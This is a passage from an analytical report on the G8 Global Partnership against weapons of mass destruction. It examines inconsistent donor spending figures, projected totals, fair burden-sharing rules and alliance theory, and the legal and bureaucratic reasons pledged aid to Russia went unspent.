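*Nonproliferation*, the G8 Research Group's assessment for the following year, raised Britain and Canada to +1 and lowered France to -1. Japan stayed at -1 and Italy at 0. The grades measured whether a government had taken new steps during the year. This is a reasonable test, but it favours a government that announces a new project over one that keeps paying for an old one.

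### Why the columns cannot be added

The combined totals in the table above are approximate because the sums in them do not all measure the same thing. The donors' reporting formats differed in five important ways.

France reported funds "contracted or appropriated" in 2007 and "contracted or almost contracted" in 2008, rather than expenditure. This explains how its cumulative total could fall from €108 million to €82 million. In 2007 France counted the whole €40 million it had promised to the shared fund for nuclear clean-up in north-west Russia, but in 2008 it counted only €13.6 million. Its figure for safety work at the Kalinin nuclear power station fell from €14.2 million to €2.2 million. Those two changes removed €38 million, and new contracts added only €12 million. By 2008 France had probably paid less than even the lower total, because that total included contracts not yet signed.

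Denmark's database recorded only commitments, so Denmark assumed it had spent them all and reported €18.3 million as both committed and spent. Belgium reported a single set of amounts, without separating commitments from spending, and some of the amounts were for years that had not yet ended.

Canada recorded money for the railway at Shchuch'ye and for the clean-up fund as spent when it transferred the money, even though the recipients had not yet spent it all. It reported that it had spent all C$33 million for the railway by March 2008. Britain, which was building the railway with Canada's money, had by then spent £11.4 million of the £16.3 million it had for the work, because it had not yet paid all the contractors. Canada also gave the clean-up fund C$32 million in the financial year 2003/04, but the fund's committee authorised its first few priority projects only in 2006. The fund therefore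 held the money unspent for two years or more after Canada had counted it as expenditure.

Transfers also create a risk of counting money twice. Six countries contributed about $34 million to an American project to replace Russia's last plutonium-producing reactors with fossil-fuel power plants. The United States mentions those contributions next to its own spending of $414 million without making clear whether that figure includes them. In 2007 Britain listed £14 million beside the railway it was building for Canada without making clear whose money it was. The British tables of 2008 are clearer because they separate British money from other donors' money.

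The donors' figures cover different periods. In the 2007 tables, American payments stop in September 2006 and Swiss payments in June 2006, while Norway's run to June 2007. Some donors also included money from before the 2002 summit. In 2007 Sweden gave a running total for some of its work since 2003, but in 2008 it mostly gave amounts for the previous year, so its total can't be worked out from the 2008 tables.

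The same problem is less obvious in the American figures. By September 2007 the Department of Defense had committed $2.21 billion since the June 2002 summit but had spent $2.31 billion. The gap was largest in the programme for destroying Russian missiles, bombers and submarines, which had commitments of $292 million and spending of $572 million. The department probably paid the difference from budgets that Congress had approved before the summit. Across all American programmes, spending exceeded commitments by about $390 million, or 8% of the American total. The Kananaskis guidelines allowed donors to count this money, although it did not result from the pledge.

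In the same entry, Russia converted its submarine spending at about 26.4 roubles to the dollar and its chemical weapons spending at about 28.6. Using the first rate for both would have raised its total in 2007 by $140 million, which is more than either France or Japan had paid in five years.

Some of the published figures are plain mistakes. The 2007 tables print four American items twice, and the Research Group's total of $3.66 billion includes both copies. The correct total is $3.63 billion. Several governments also mixed up decimal points and the commas that separate thousands. Britain's 2008 entry gives the cost of managing its submarine projects as "some £2,080m". It means £2.08 million, as the previous year's figure of £1.845 million confirms. In 2007 a British project in Kazakhstan appears as "GBP4.12" in a column of thousands, which would be £4,120 instead of the intended £4 million.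 The Research Group's total of £118 million seems to leave out that £4 million.

Most of these problems change a donor's total by less than a tenth, but the percentages for France, Japan and Britain could easily be wrong by ten points or more. The broad ranking is the same whichever way one counts, with Italy far behind and the United States spending more than the seven other donors combined.

### The total in 2012

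Subject to those warnings, the payments reported in the 2008 tables come to about $10.8 billion, or $7.6 billion without Russia. The final figure is harder to establish. In its report for 2009, the G8 acknowledged that its members still had to finish turning their initial pledges into projects. With three years left, some of the money was still uncommitted.

The State Department's *Global Partnership 2012* (2012), a web page from the year the United States chaired the Partnership, has the most useful total for the end of the decade. By then the Partnership had 24 members and had "allocated about $21 billion worldwide", which on its face was about $1 billion more than the leaders' target.

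But allocated money is closer to money committed than to money spent. The State Department also gave no breakdown by donor, so the total does not show which governments were generous and which were not. Britain took the chair the following year. The Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Global Partnership Against the Spread of Materials and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2013) describes that year's meetings and new projects and lists what the Partnership had achieved since 2002, but it does not report what each member had spent.

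If every donor except Russia had committed its full pledge, together they would account for about $17.6 billion of the $21 billion at 2007 exchange rates. The other $3.4 billion must therefore have come from Russia or from governments that went beyond their pledges. Russia is the most likely source, since it had already spent $3.2 billion by 2008.

A simple projection supports that reading. Suppose each donor had kept paying at its average rate up to 2007 or 2008 until the middle of 2012. The results, in billions of dollars, would be:

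| | Reported in 2008 | Projected to mid-2012 | Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, European Union | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Smaller donors | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Russia | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **10.8** | **19.5** | **19.6** |

If the United States had continued at its faster pace of 2006–07, it would have spent about $10.6 billion and the total would have been $20.9 billion, very close to the State Department's figure. Without Russia, the projected total is $14 billion to $15.4 billion. So the Partnership may well have reached $20 billion in payments as well as allocations, but probably only because Russia spent far more on its own weapons than it had promised.

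The projected $4.5 billion for the seven other large donors is about 60% of their pledges. It could be too low, because four of them had big payments still to come in 2008: Canada for the plant at Kizner, Japan for four more submarines under contracts worth ¥4.1 billion, and Germany and Italy for chemical weapons work at Pochep. Germany also planned to spend €300 million on a waste centre at Sayda Bay, but that work was to run until 2014, so some of the cost would fall outside the ten years. The projection could also be too high, because it counts Britain's enlarged total and France's unsigned contracts as payments.

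The seven cannot have paid much less than the $2.6 billion they had reported by 2008, and they would have paid $7.3 billion if all of them had reached their ceilings. To get near that total, they would have had to spend more than $1.1 billion a year from 2008, about two and a half times their earlier average. Even then, the American half would have been larger. On the projected figures, the seven paid a little under half as much as the United States.

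## What a fair share would have been

On the projected figures, the United States paid about two-thirds of the money that came from outside Russia. Whether that was too much depends on the rule used to divide the cost. The leaders' phrase "according to their respective means" was too vague to determine each country's share.

Governments that share a cost tend to appeal to one of four rules:

- ability to pay, under which each country's share of the bill equals its share of the group's income;
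- benefit received, under which each country pays in proportion to what it gains;
- responsibility for the danger, under which whoever created the danger pays to remove it;
- equal shares, under which every country pays the same amount.

### Ability to pay

The table below covers only the G7, because Russia was the recipient and the European Union has no income apart from its members'. The GDP figures are International Monetary Fund estimates for 2002. The table lists the Japanese, British and French pledges as made in US dollars, and converts the euro and Canadian dollar pledges at 2002 exchange rates. The French figure is disputed, because the Government of Canada lists it as €750 million, or about $706 million, which would lower France's share of the pledges from 5.1% to 4.8% and barely change the others. The last column shows what each country would have owed if the seven had split the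 whole $20 billion in proportion to GDP.

| Donor | GDP ($ billion) | Share of GDP | Pledge ($ million) | Share of pledges | $20 billion divided by GDP ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10,929 | 48.4% | 10,000 | 68.1% | 9,674 |
| Japan | 4,246 | 18.8% | 200 | 1.4% | 3,758 |
| Germany | 2,101 | 9.3% | 1,400 | 9.5% | 1,860 |
| United Kingdom | 1,786 | 7.9% | 750 | 5.1% | 1,581 |
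| France | 1,491 | 6.6% | 750 | 5.1% | 1,320 |
| Italy | 1,281 | 5.7% | 941 | 6.4% | 1,134 |
| Canada | 760 | 3.4% | 637 | 4.3% | 673 |
| **Total** | **22,594** | **100%** | **14,678** | **100%** | **20,000** |

The United States had 48% of the group's GDP ($10.9 trillion of $22.6 trillion) and made 68% of the pledges ($10 billion of $14.7 billion). Canada had 3.4% of the GDP ($760 billion) and made 4.3% of the pledges ($637 million). Germany's two shares were almost equal. Japan had nearly 20% of the GDP but made only about 1.4% of the pledges.

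The United States and Canada each promised almost exactly their proportionate part of the $20 billion. Their shares look large in these percentages only because the others promised less. Britain and France each offered roughly half of their part. Japan offered $3.6 billion less than its part, which is two-thirds of the G7 shortfall.

So "10 plus 10" was close to an ability-to-pay rule if only the G7 countries are counted. If every contributing country is counted, including those that paid only through the European Union, the American share of the group's income falls to 40%, and the American share of the $20 billion falls to $8 billion.

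The World Bank's figures for gross national income, which also counts income from abroad, give nearly the same shares. Adjusting them for price differences lowers Japan's share to 16% and raises Canada's to 4.2%, about the same as its share of the pledges. Under a stricter version of the rule, countries with higher incomes per head would contribute a larger proportion of their income, as in a progressive income tax. That would raise the contributions of the United States ($35,060 a head) and Japan ($33,550) and reduce Italy's ($18,960).

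### The European Union's double role

Taxpayers in Germany, Britain, France and Italy paid through both their national governments and the EU budget. These were separate sums, so the EU's €1 billion can be added to the national pledges without double counting. But the EU's GDP is the combined GDP of its members, so giving the EU its own line in the GDP column would count these four countries' GDP twice.

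A fairer comparison includes each country's part of the European Union's pledge. If the fifteen countries that belonged to the Union in 2002 each financed the pledge in proportion to GDP, Germany's part was about $212 million, Britain's $180 million, France's $150 million and Italy's $129 million. Britain's rebate from the EU budget made its real part smaller. With this money included, Italy promised 94% of its proportionate share of the $20 billion, Germany 87%, France 68% and Britain 59%.

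The correction matters more for smaller members. The Netherlands pledged $23 million of its own and would have paid about $48 million through the Union. Spain is not on the Arms Control Association's 2007 list of partners, yet on the same assumption it was paying for about $71 million of the Union's pledge. These estimates depend on counting the Union's spending on civil nuclear safety, which was most of what it did, as a contribution.

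### Equal shares and responsibility

Equal shares would have cost each G7 member $2.9 billion, which was 0.03% of a year's GDP for the United States and 0.38% for Canada. If all twenty donor countries other than Russia had paid equally, New Zealand would have owed $1 billion, or 1.6% of its GDP. Equal division makes sense for countries of similar size, but the donors varied widely. The American formula was partly an equal division, since it split the total evenly between the United States and everyone else combined.

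Under the responsibility rule, Russia would have paid for everything, since it had inherited the arsenal and accepted the legal duty to destroy the chemical weapons. Twenty billion dollars was 5.4% of its 2002 GDP, or about half a percent a year for ten years. The Russian government could not pay its guards and was unlikely to find that money, and the danger to other countries would have been the same whoever was to blame. The United States arguably shared responsibility too, since it had taken part in the arms race.

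The practical objection weakened quickly. Russia's GDP in dollars rose from $370 billion in 2002 to almost $1.8 trillion in 2008, and Russia spent far more on its own weapons than it had pledged. The actual division therefore moved towards the responsibility rule, although no one had agreed to it.

### Who benefited

Benefit is the hardest basis for dividing the cost, because protection from nuclear theft has no market price to show what it is worth to each country, and a government that expects to pay according to the benefit it reports has a reason to understate it. If every country gains in proportion to the wealth it has at risk, shares based on benefit are the same as shares based on ability to pay. But if the most likely targets of terrorism gain most, the United States could reasonably have owed more than 48% after September 2001.

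Geography is a better guide to fair shares of the submarine work. Of the 198 submarines that Russia had retired by the end of 2006, 120 belonged to its Northern Fleet and 78 to its Pacific Fleet, according to the Arms Control Association. At $7 million each, scrapping all 78 Pacific boats would cost about $546 million, more than twice Japan's whole pledge. Russia had already scrapped 51 of them by then, many without Japanese help, and scrapping the other 27 would cost about $190 million.

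Japan benefited from that work whether or not it paid, and this affects both how much governments choose to pay and how much they should pay.

### Why large countries tend to overpay

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) set out the standard explanation in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. They call something a collective good if nobody who shares the goal can be excluded from its benefits, or if one more beneficiary costs the others little or nothing. Securing a warhead against theft by terrorists meets both tests.

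The model assumes that each government decides separately how much to give, in its own interest and without considering how its allies will react. Contributions are added together, and every country faces the same constant cost per unit. A government therefore keeps paying until one more unit is worth less to it than the unit costs, ignoring what that unit is worth to anyone else.

Suppose it costs $10 million to secure a site. The first site is worth $30 million to a large country, and each further site is worth $1 million less than the one before. Every site is worth half as much to a small country. Alone, the large country would secure 21 sites and the small one 11. In an alliance, the large country still secures 21. The small country benefits from all of them, and a 22nd would be worth only $4.5 million to it, so it pays nothing. But the 22nd site would be worth $13.5 million to the two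 countries together, and both could gain by sharing the cost of securing the 22nd, 23rd and 24th sites.

As the model predicts, the allies in the example buy too little, and the larger one pays more than its share of the benefit. "Larger" here means placing a higher absolute value on the good, usually because of a bigger economy. The result is less extreme if the model allows for the strain that high spending puts on the larger country's budget, but the imbalance remains.

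Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by gross national product and by the percentage of it that they spent on defence in 1964. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.49, meaning that members with larger economies tended to spend a larger percentage. For NATO's shared depots and pipelines it was −0.54, as smaller members tended to contribute a larger share of their income. Members had negotiated a fixed percentage of whatever those facilities cost, so a country that paid 5% of the cost of an extra pipeline got the whole pipeline. Smaller members also gained from construction on their own soil, so the fixed percentages may not fully explain why they contributed a larger share.

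Olson and Zeckhauser cite a similar proposal by the economist Thomas Schelling to fix each country's share and leave the total open. The leaders at Kananaskis instead fixed a total, or at least a maximum, and left the shares open. Extra German spending brought no extra American spending, because the United States was going to spend its $1 billion a year anyway. If it had offered to match every new dollar from its allies, a dollar's worth of security would have cost them 50 cents. Within the Partnership, only the EU budget worked much like the NATO pipelines, since members shared the cost of whatever the Union spent.

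The model fits the decade before Kananaskis very well. The United States then paid for almost 90% of the G7's threat reduction, though it had less than half of the group's income. The model fits 2002 less well, because American spending stayed about the same while the other six members promised roughly five times what they had been spending each year. They may have valued the work more after the September attacks, or they may have wanted to avoid embarrassment at a summit. The model is consistent with either explanation, but it did not predict the change.

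It also does not settle what anyone ought to pay. Olson and Zeckhauser insist that no moral conclusion follows from their model, and they thought American appeals to fairness were likely to be divisive. They also mention a thesis by Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou, who judged NATO members' contributions by the progressive rates of British income tax and found that the United States was paying about the right amount.

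### Private gains

A country may also get something from its contribution that its allies do not. Olson and Zeckhauser's example is Portugal, which might raise troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola and thereby also strengthen NATO. Later economists developed the idea into the joint-product model, in which one payment buys both a shared benefit and a private one. The model predicts that governments will pay more, and leave less to their allies, when more of the benefit is private.

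The Partnership gave donors many opportunities to benefit privately, because each could hire its own companies and deal first with the hazards nearest home. Olson and Zeckhauser argued that allies contribute more money when their purposes differ somewhat, so they would probably have approved of this arrangement.

The legal limits on what the Pentagon could scrap had a similar effect, because other countries could not leave the general-purpose submarines to the United States. Canada and Japan both paid to scrap Victor-class submarines, which are of this type. The theory of alliances would predict this too, since a smaller country has more reason to pay for what its large ally does not provide.

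### The least protected site

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, questioned the assumption that the amount of a public good is the sum of all contributions. Under his weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much of the good as the smallest contributor provides. If each farmer on an island maintains one stretch of a sea wall, the island floods when the water rises above the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

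Free riding should be most common under the best-shot rule and least common under the weakest-link rule, where a farmer who neglects his stretch floods his own fields and no neighbour can make up for it by building higher. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these predictions with people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed them.

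Donors could free-ride on one another because any donor with access could pay for any site, so one donor's money could replace another's, as in Olson and Zeckhauser's model. Protection against theft looks like a weakest-link problem, since a thief needs only one badly guarded building, but contributors to such a problem have little reason to free-ride only if each controls its own link. Russia controlled all of the links here and so had a veto, which it used when it kept foreigners out of its military biological institutes.

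The weakest-link rule is more useful for explaining why a rich country would pay to secure another country's stores at all. Once its own stores are well guarded, its next million dollars may do more good at the worst-guarded site abroad. The rule also makes comparing donors' shares of the money less informative, because a donor that fixes the worst-guarded site can add more safety than one that spends ten times as much on a site with decent guards.

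### Norway, Japan and Canada

The US economy was about 56 times the size of Norway's, so the basic theory of alliances predicts that Norway would pay almost nothing. But Norway pledged $48 for every $100,000 of its GDP, ten times Japan's rate and slightly above the rate of Britain's national pledge. The obvious explanation is that Norway stood to benefit directly, since old submarines were leaking in the Barents Sea off its coast. Norway and Canada also led the work of replacing radioactive power sources in Russian lighthouses.

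Neither a border with Russia nor wealth alone explains the size of Norway's pledge. Finland has a much longer border with Russia but pledged only $10 per $100,000 of GDP, or about $20 with its part of the EU pledge. Switzerland, the only country in the World Bank's main table with a higher income per head than Norway, and only slightly higher, pledged about $3 per $100,000. Norway was unusual in being both rich and exposed to pollution at sea, but one example is not enough to show that this combination explains its pledge.

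Private benefit explains Japan's choice of projects better than the amount it paid. Its main project, Star of Hope, was to dismantle five Victor-class submarines by 2010, according to the G8 Research Group. The submarines were a hazard in the Sea of Japan. But Japan pledged less than $5 per $100,000 of GDP, even though its wealth and location both suggested it would give a lot.

A rival explanation is Japan's dispute with Russia over four islands that Soviet forces occupied in 1945. The two countries have never signed a peace treaty, and a Japanese government might well have found it awkward to send billions to Moscow. Still, the dispute did not block all cooperation. The two governments had held four rounds of a "strategic dialogue" by April 2008, and in March 2008 Toshiba signed an agreement with Russia's state nuclear company to design and build power plants. This is only weak evidence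 against the explanation, because a commercial deal is easier to defend at home than aid.

Japan also had the only G7 economy that shrank in 2002, by 0.7%. But Germany's grew by just 0.2%, and Germany pledged seven times as much. The dispute is probably the better explanation, but neither convincingly accounts for a pledge so far below the others.

Canada seems to be the opposite case, a distant country that pledged a lot. Its pledge was slightly less than its proportionate share of the $20 billion target, which makes the size of the pledge much less puzzling. But this doesn't explain why Canada came so close to its share when most of the others did not, especially as it was starting almost from nothing.

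Canada may have pledged as much as it did because it hosted the summit. It drafted the principles and guidelines and was the first chair of the senior officials' group, so it was asking other governments for money and would have found it hard to offer little itself. In the joint-product model, the prestige of a successful summit is a private benefit. The Government of Canada's report to parliament quotes Prime Minister Paul Martin making a similar point: "There is no contradiction between Canada doing well and Canada doing good." But Canada was the only host when governments made their pledges, so nobody can separate the effect of hosting from everything else about Canada.

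### How much the pattern proves

Olson and Zeckhauser's test, applied to the Partnership, compares donors' ranking by GDP with their ranking by pledge relative to GDP. Each EU member's pledge here includes its estimated part of the Union's pledge. Among the G7, there is almost no correlation between the two rankings (−0.14), and the correlation is also close to zero when payments reported by 2008 are used instead of pledges. Across all eighteen countries that made a national pledge, the correlation is at least as strong as in NATO, at between about 0.5 and 0.6 depending on how one orders the smallest pledges.

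The two results differ because nearly all the donors outside the G7 pledged very little. Norway was the only one whose rate came close to that of any G7 member other than Japan. The theory of alliances predicts this for small countries. It could also have happened because the leaders who announced the Partnership felt more bound by it than governments that joined a year or two later.

Economic size alone cannot explain the pledges, because Japan, the second-largest economy, made the smallest pledge in the G7 relative to its income. Distance from Russia cannot explain them either, because Finland, which borders Russia, pledged less relative to its income than Canada did. The figures cannot separate the effect of having a large economy from the effect of having been at the summit, because no donor outside the G7 had an economy as large as a member's. The largest of those economies, South Korea's,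 was smaller than Canada's.

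## Why pledged money went unspent

By the spring of 2008 Norway had paid 70% of its pledge and Italy had paid 3%. Both were scrapping old submarines in north-west Russia, and both had to deal with the same Russian agencies. Between a pledge and a payment there were normally eight steps:

1. The donor's parliament approves a budget.
2. The donor and Russia negotiate an agreement.
3. Each side ratifies it, which may take a vote in parliament.
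4. Russia protects the donor from lawsuits and exempts the aid from tax.
5. Russia lets the donor's staff into the site.
6. The donor signs a contract with a shipyard or builder.
7. An inspector confirms that the contractor has done the work.
8. The donor pays.

Donors' legal agreements usually included terms on liability, tax and access, so a dispute over any of these could hold up everything else. Flournoy (2005), an adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Congress in *The G-8 Global Partnership* that every donor had had trouble with legal agreements, liability or access.

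### Budgets

In 1999 the US Congress cancelled $130 million for building the chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuch'ye, and it restored construction money only in 2002. The United States then set aside $540 million for the plant, but funding remained uneven. The plant was supposed to open in time for Russia's April 2007 deadline for destroying its stock, but by 2006 the opening had slipped to late 2008 at the earliest. Wintrol also blames a shortage of skilled labour, bankrupt subcontractors and delays in the Russian government.

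Italy had money for the plant at Shchuch'ye but no project to spend it on. Its parliament authorised €2.5 million for each of 2004 and 2005, according to a law published by the Italian Chamber of Deputies. In 2008 the GPWG tables still listed €5 million as unspent, because the original project was already complete and the Italian and Russian governments had not found another. Italy had shown it could spend money in Russia by finishing a €7.7 million section of gas pipeline for the same plant in 2004.

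### Italy's two agreements

Italy and Russia signed their €360 million submarine agreement on 5 November 2003. Some of its terms departed from Russian law, so the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, had to approve it. The Russian government did not decide to send it to the Duma until the end of March 2005, when eight projects were ready to start (Bellona, 2005). Parliament approved it in June and President Putin signed it on 1 July, according to a later report by Bellona (2005).

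Italy's parliament finished ratifying the agreement after Russia's did. The ratification law, the Italian Senate's *Ratifica ed esecuzione dell'Accordo di cooperazione tra il Governo della Repubblica italiana* (2005), passed the upper house on 28 July. It spread the money over the years 2005 to 2013, so part of it would fall outside the Partnership's ten years even if everything went to plan. The agreement came into force on 17 November 2005, two years after it was signed. The Duma had not received the text until about 17 months after the signing. Italy may have been waiting for Russia, or it may have been slow as well.

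Italy signed its first contract to dismantle a submarine in July 2006, and the shipyard finished the job in January 2008, more than four years after the initial agreement was signed.

The second agreement, also worth €360 million, was for the chemical weapons plant at Pochep, and it did even worse. RIA Novosti's *Italy to help Russia destroy chemical weapons* reports that a committee of Russia's upper house had backed the agreement. The article is undated, but its conversion of €360 million into $565 million suggests mid-2008. If so, Russia was still ratifying the agreement well over four years after signing it. The Partnership's 2009 report, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names Germany and Switzerland, but not Italy, as the countries helping at Pochep.

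### Lawsuits and taxes

If a foreign company caused a serious accident while cutting the reactor out of an old submarine, victims might sue the company or the government that hired it, and the damages could be many times the value of the contract. Donors therefore wanted Russia to promise not to sue them and to pay if anyone else did.

For nuclear clean-up, Russia and a group of mostly European donors settled these terms in a treaty known as MNEPR, which the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as *Framework Agreement on a Multilateral Nuclear Environmental Programme in the Russian Federation* (2005). They said they were ready to negotiate in March 1999 and signed in May 2003, so the talks had already gone on for three years when the leaders met at Kananaskis.

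Under the treaty's liability protocol, Russia gave up the right to sue donors and their contractors, and it agreed to defend them and cover the damages if a third party sued over a nuclear accident in Russia. Russia could still bring claims against individuals who had caused harm on purpose. According to Flournoy, Russia insisted on this exception, while the United States preferred complete protection for its personnel. The United States signed the treaty but did not join the protocol.

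Under the treaty, Russia exempted the aid from customs duties and taxes. Otherwise, if it had charged duty on a donated crane, for example, part of the gift would have gone to the Russian treasury. Russia also promised to obtain letters from local authorities confirming that they would not tax the aid. A tax demand was a valid reason for suspending a project.

The agreement was much weaker on access. Russia agreed to let donors into the sites, but where Russian law restricted entry, the two sides had to work out a procedure in the separate agreement for each project. A donor could examine its equipment within sixty days of asking, "if possible" at the place where Russia was using it. The hardest arguments about access would therefore recur at each sensitive site.

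Even so, having a common text saved time. The MNEPR treaty and its protocol applied provisionally from the day of signature, so donors could start work before their parliaments ratified them. This may be why Britain could pay for submarine work before it ratified the protocol in April 2006. Italy had not signed MNEPR. Sergei Antipov, deputy head of the Russian nuclear agency, told reporters that Italy's bilateral agreement largely repeated MNEPR's approach, so Italy had spent two years getting roughly the same terms its neighbours already had. MNEPR would not have helped at Pochep, because it did not cover chemical weapons.

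### The plutonium money

Several governments had offered to help Russia dispose of its 34 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium, a programme whose cost Flournoy puts at $2 billion. From 2003 the work almost stopped because Washington and Moscow could not agree on who would be legally responsible for an accident.

Other donors then could not spend the money they had pledged. Canada had committed C$65 million and France €70 million, but both were waiting for a multilateral agreement, and in 2008 neither had spent any of it. Canada told the working group that it was ready to pay as soon as the necessary arrangements existed, and France reported "no progress" in the talks. Canada had built up its other programmes quickly, so its officials were probably not to blame for this delay.

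A much smaller French item was delayed for a similar reason. France wanted to spend up to €2 million on preliminary studies, but its previous agreement with Russia had ended in 2002. It sent Moscow a draft replacement in November 2004 and was still waiting in 2008.

Japan avoided the liability dispute by having two Japanese organisations work directly with a Russian research institute to make and test reactor fuel from surplus weapons plutonium. By March 2008 Japan had spent $6.5 million of the $7.1 million set aside for the project, and the institute had made 21 fuel assemblies containing 120 kilograms of plutonium. But a research contract could not pay for an industrial plant, and 120 kilograms is only about a third of one per cent of the 34 tonnes.

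Russia eventually withdrew from the plutonium agreement altogether, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

### The empty store at Mayak

At Mayak, in the Urals, the United States did spend the money and got a building, but Russia left it empty for more than two years.

The Mayak store was supposed to hold fissile material from dismantled warheads. The project began in 1992, when the United States agreed to spend $15 million on the design. *Mayak Fissile Material Storage Facility* (1998), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes a building for about 50,000 containers, with the two governments sharing the cost. Rosatom, the Russian nuclear agency, later put the American contribution at $397.5 million. Builders finished the store in December 2003, but the two governments had not agreed on how the Americans would check what went into it.

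Russia began loading plutonium into the store in July 2006. By then the governments had resolved their disagreements over transparency, access and liability, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Mayak Production Association*. The terms are unclear. Russia may have accepted inspections, or the United States may have decided that it was better to have the plutonium under guard than to keep arguing.

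Russia also reduced the amount of plutonium it planned to keep in the store, originally 50 tonnes. Bellona reported that the two countries had never signed a formal agreement on the store's form and structure, so the head of the nuclear agency was free to reduce it. The store now holds 25 tonnes, according to NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024).

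Most of the construction at Mayak took place before the Kananaskis summit, so it accounts for very little of the money that went unspent afterwards. But Mayak does explain why donors were reluctant to pay first and negotiate later, because the Americans had no more construction money to withhold once the building was finished.

### Leonidovka

Germany set aside €140 million to provide a complete thermal destruction unit for the chemical weapons plant at Leonidovka, and its foreign ministry hired a German company for preliminary engineering. In September 2006 Russia decided to build the plant without German help. Germany cancelled the contract at once, having spent €4 million.

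Six months later the two governments signed an agreement to spend the same €140 million at Pochep, and by the time of the 2008 tables Germany had spent €15 million there. Italy, which had signed an agreement for the plant more than three years before Germany, had spent nothing.

The comparison is a little unfair to Italy, because Germany had been helping Russia destroy chemical weapons since the 1990s. When Germany allocated €29.7 million for this work in 2003, it already had a legal basis in an agreement from October 1993, according to Interfax's *Russia agrees with German plan of distribution of funds*. It also had officials and contractors who knew the Russians, while a new donor had to start without an agreement or these contacts.

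The reason Russia turned the Germans away is unclear. It accepted some foreign help at Leonidovka, signing an agreement with Switzerland in 2007 for an electrical substation there. Russia had become much richer since 2002 and may have decided it could manage the main plant more easily by itself.

### Who was to blame

Donors mostly blamed Russia. Annalisa Giannella, the European Union's senior nonproliferation official, said the difficulties of working there did not encourage the Union to plan more projects. Wintrol describes complicated procedures for approving agreements, including votes in the Duma, and Russia's refusal to let foreigners see the places where it had installed equipment they had paid for. Western governments then had trouble convincing their parliaments that the money was well spent.

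The Russian government took 17 months to send Italy's submarine agreement to parliament. The government's reorganisation in 2004 may have caused some of that delay, and Flournoy says it complicated negotiations with donors. Russia had to name a new authority for the MNEPR protocol that June, barely two months after the protocol came into force.

The delay at Zheleznogorsk, in Siberia, had a purely Russian cause. The United States was paying for a power station there to replace a reactor that made plutonium. In early 2006 about $40 million was on hold, mainly because Rosatom, the regional government and the federal energy agency had not decided who would own the station, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Russia Fissile Material and Nuclear Fuel Cycle Chronology* (2009). The planned opening moved from 2007 to 2010. Under the same American programme, Russia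 shut one reactor at Seversk eight months early, in April 2008, and the other in June. But Seversk needed only repairs to an existing power station, which is easier than building a new one.

The rival explanation is that foreign money was slow to arrive, tied to the donors' own companies and badly coordinated. Some of this criticism came from the donors' side. Laura Holgate, a former American official who had helped to manage the aid, told Wintrol that governments were not agreeing on priorities or coordinating their projects. Flournoy blamed the delays in France and Italy partly on weak national leadership and cumbersome ratification at home. On the Russian side, a man named Demidov complained in an interview described by Bellona that the Pentagon had refused to buy a $700,000 telephone system for the store at Mayak and still had not approved its radiation monitors.

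The dates on which governments ratified the MNEPR protocol support the charge that European governments were slow. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol on claims, legal proceedings and indemnification to the Framework agreement* lists Russia's ratification in March 2004. Six of the nine European governments that ratified did so later: France and Finland at the end of that year, the Netherlands, Germany and Belgium in 2005, and Britain in 2006. Britain took almost three years to ratify, so it had little ground to complain about delays in the Duma.

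The complaint about tied money is less convincing. Donors favoured their own companies, which may have given Russia worse value, and MNEPR allowed them to award contracts under their own laws. Germany also favoured its own companies but still spent quickly, so tied aid was not necessarily slow. Germany agreed to help with the chemical weapons plant at Kambarka in 2003, construction began in 2004, and the plant opened in March 2006. By 2008 Germany had spent €149 million of the €153 million it had committed.

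The gap between an agreement and the first contract or transfer of money varied enormously:

| Donor and project | Agreement | First contract or transfer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Pochep | November 2003 | none by 2008 | over 4 years |
| Italy, submarines | November 2003 | July 2006 | 32 months |
| Japan, five submarines | November 2005 | September 2006 | 10 months |
| New Zealand, Zheleznogorsk, through the United States | 27 June 2006 | 30 June 2006 | 3 days |

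Russian procedure can't be the whole explanation, since some donors managed to spend money under it. Norway, Germany and Britain all had experience in Russia, but Canada started with almost nothing in 2002. Within three years it had negotiated an agreement, created a department to run the programme and begun to pay for projects. Flournoy presented this as an example of what other governments could do if their leaders cared enough.

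Canada's success is also limited as evidence because Canada chose work that Russia wanted, such as scrapping submarines and destroying nerve agent. When a project depended on a wider agreement, as with plutonium, Canada got no further than France. A determined donor could speed up its own part of the process, but it couldn't make Russia and the United States settle their dispute.

Both accounts also leave out much of the unpaid money. Italy's two agreements, together with the sums that Canada, France, Britain and Japan had intended for plutonium, total about $1.4 billion at 2007 exchange rates. By 2008 the seven large donors other than the United States and Russia still had about $4.7 billion of their pledges to pay. The best-known disputes therefore account for less than a third of the unpaid amount, even if all the Italian money is counted as blocked.

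Much of the rest had not reached negotiation. France pledged up to €525 million, but its individual commitments in the 2008 tables add up to about €196 million, including the money for plutonium. France listed no project for the remaining roughly €330 million, nearly two-thirds of the pledge, so there were no proposed contracts for Russian officials to delay. Giannella's remark suggests an indirect connection, since a government that has had a bad experience with one project will be less keen to propose another. But because the pledge was for "up to" €525 million, France could also leave money unassigned without breaking its promise.

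### What the donors learned

The partners met in February 2007 to review the first five years. The resulting *Global Partnership Review* (2007), by the G8 Global Partnership Working Group, concluded that donors needed adequate information, access to sites and exemption from tax. It said they should have the legal arrangements in place before starting a project and then sign a contract quickly. Funding also had to be predictable, because contractors could not plan around a budget that changed every year.

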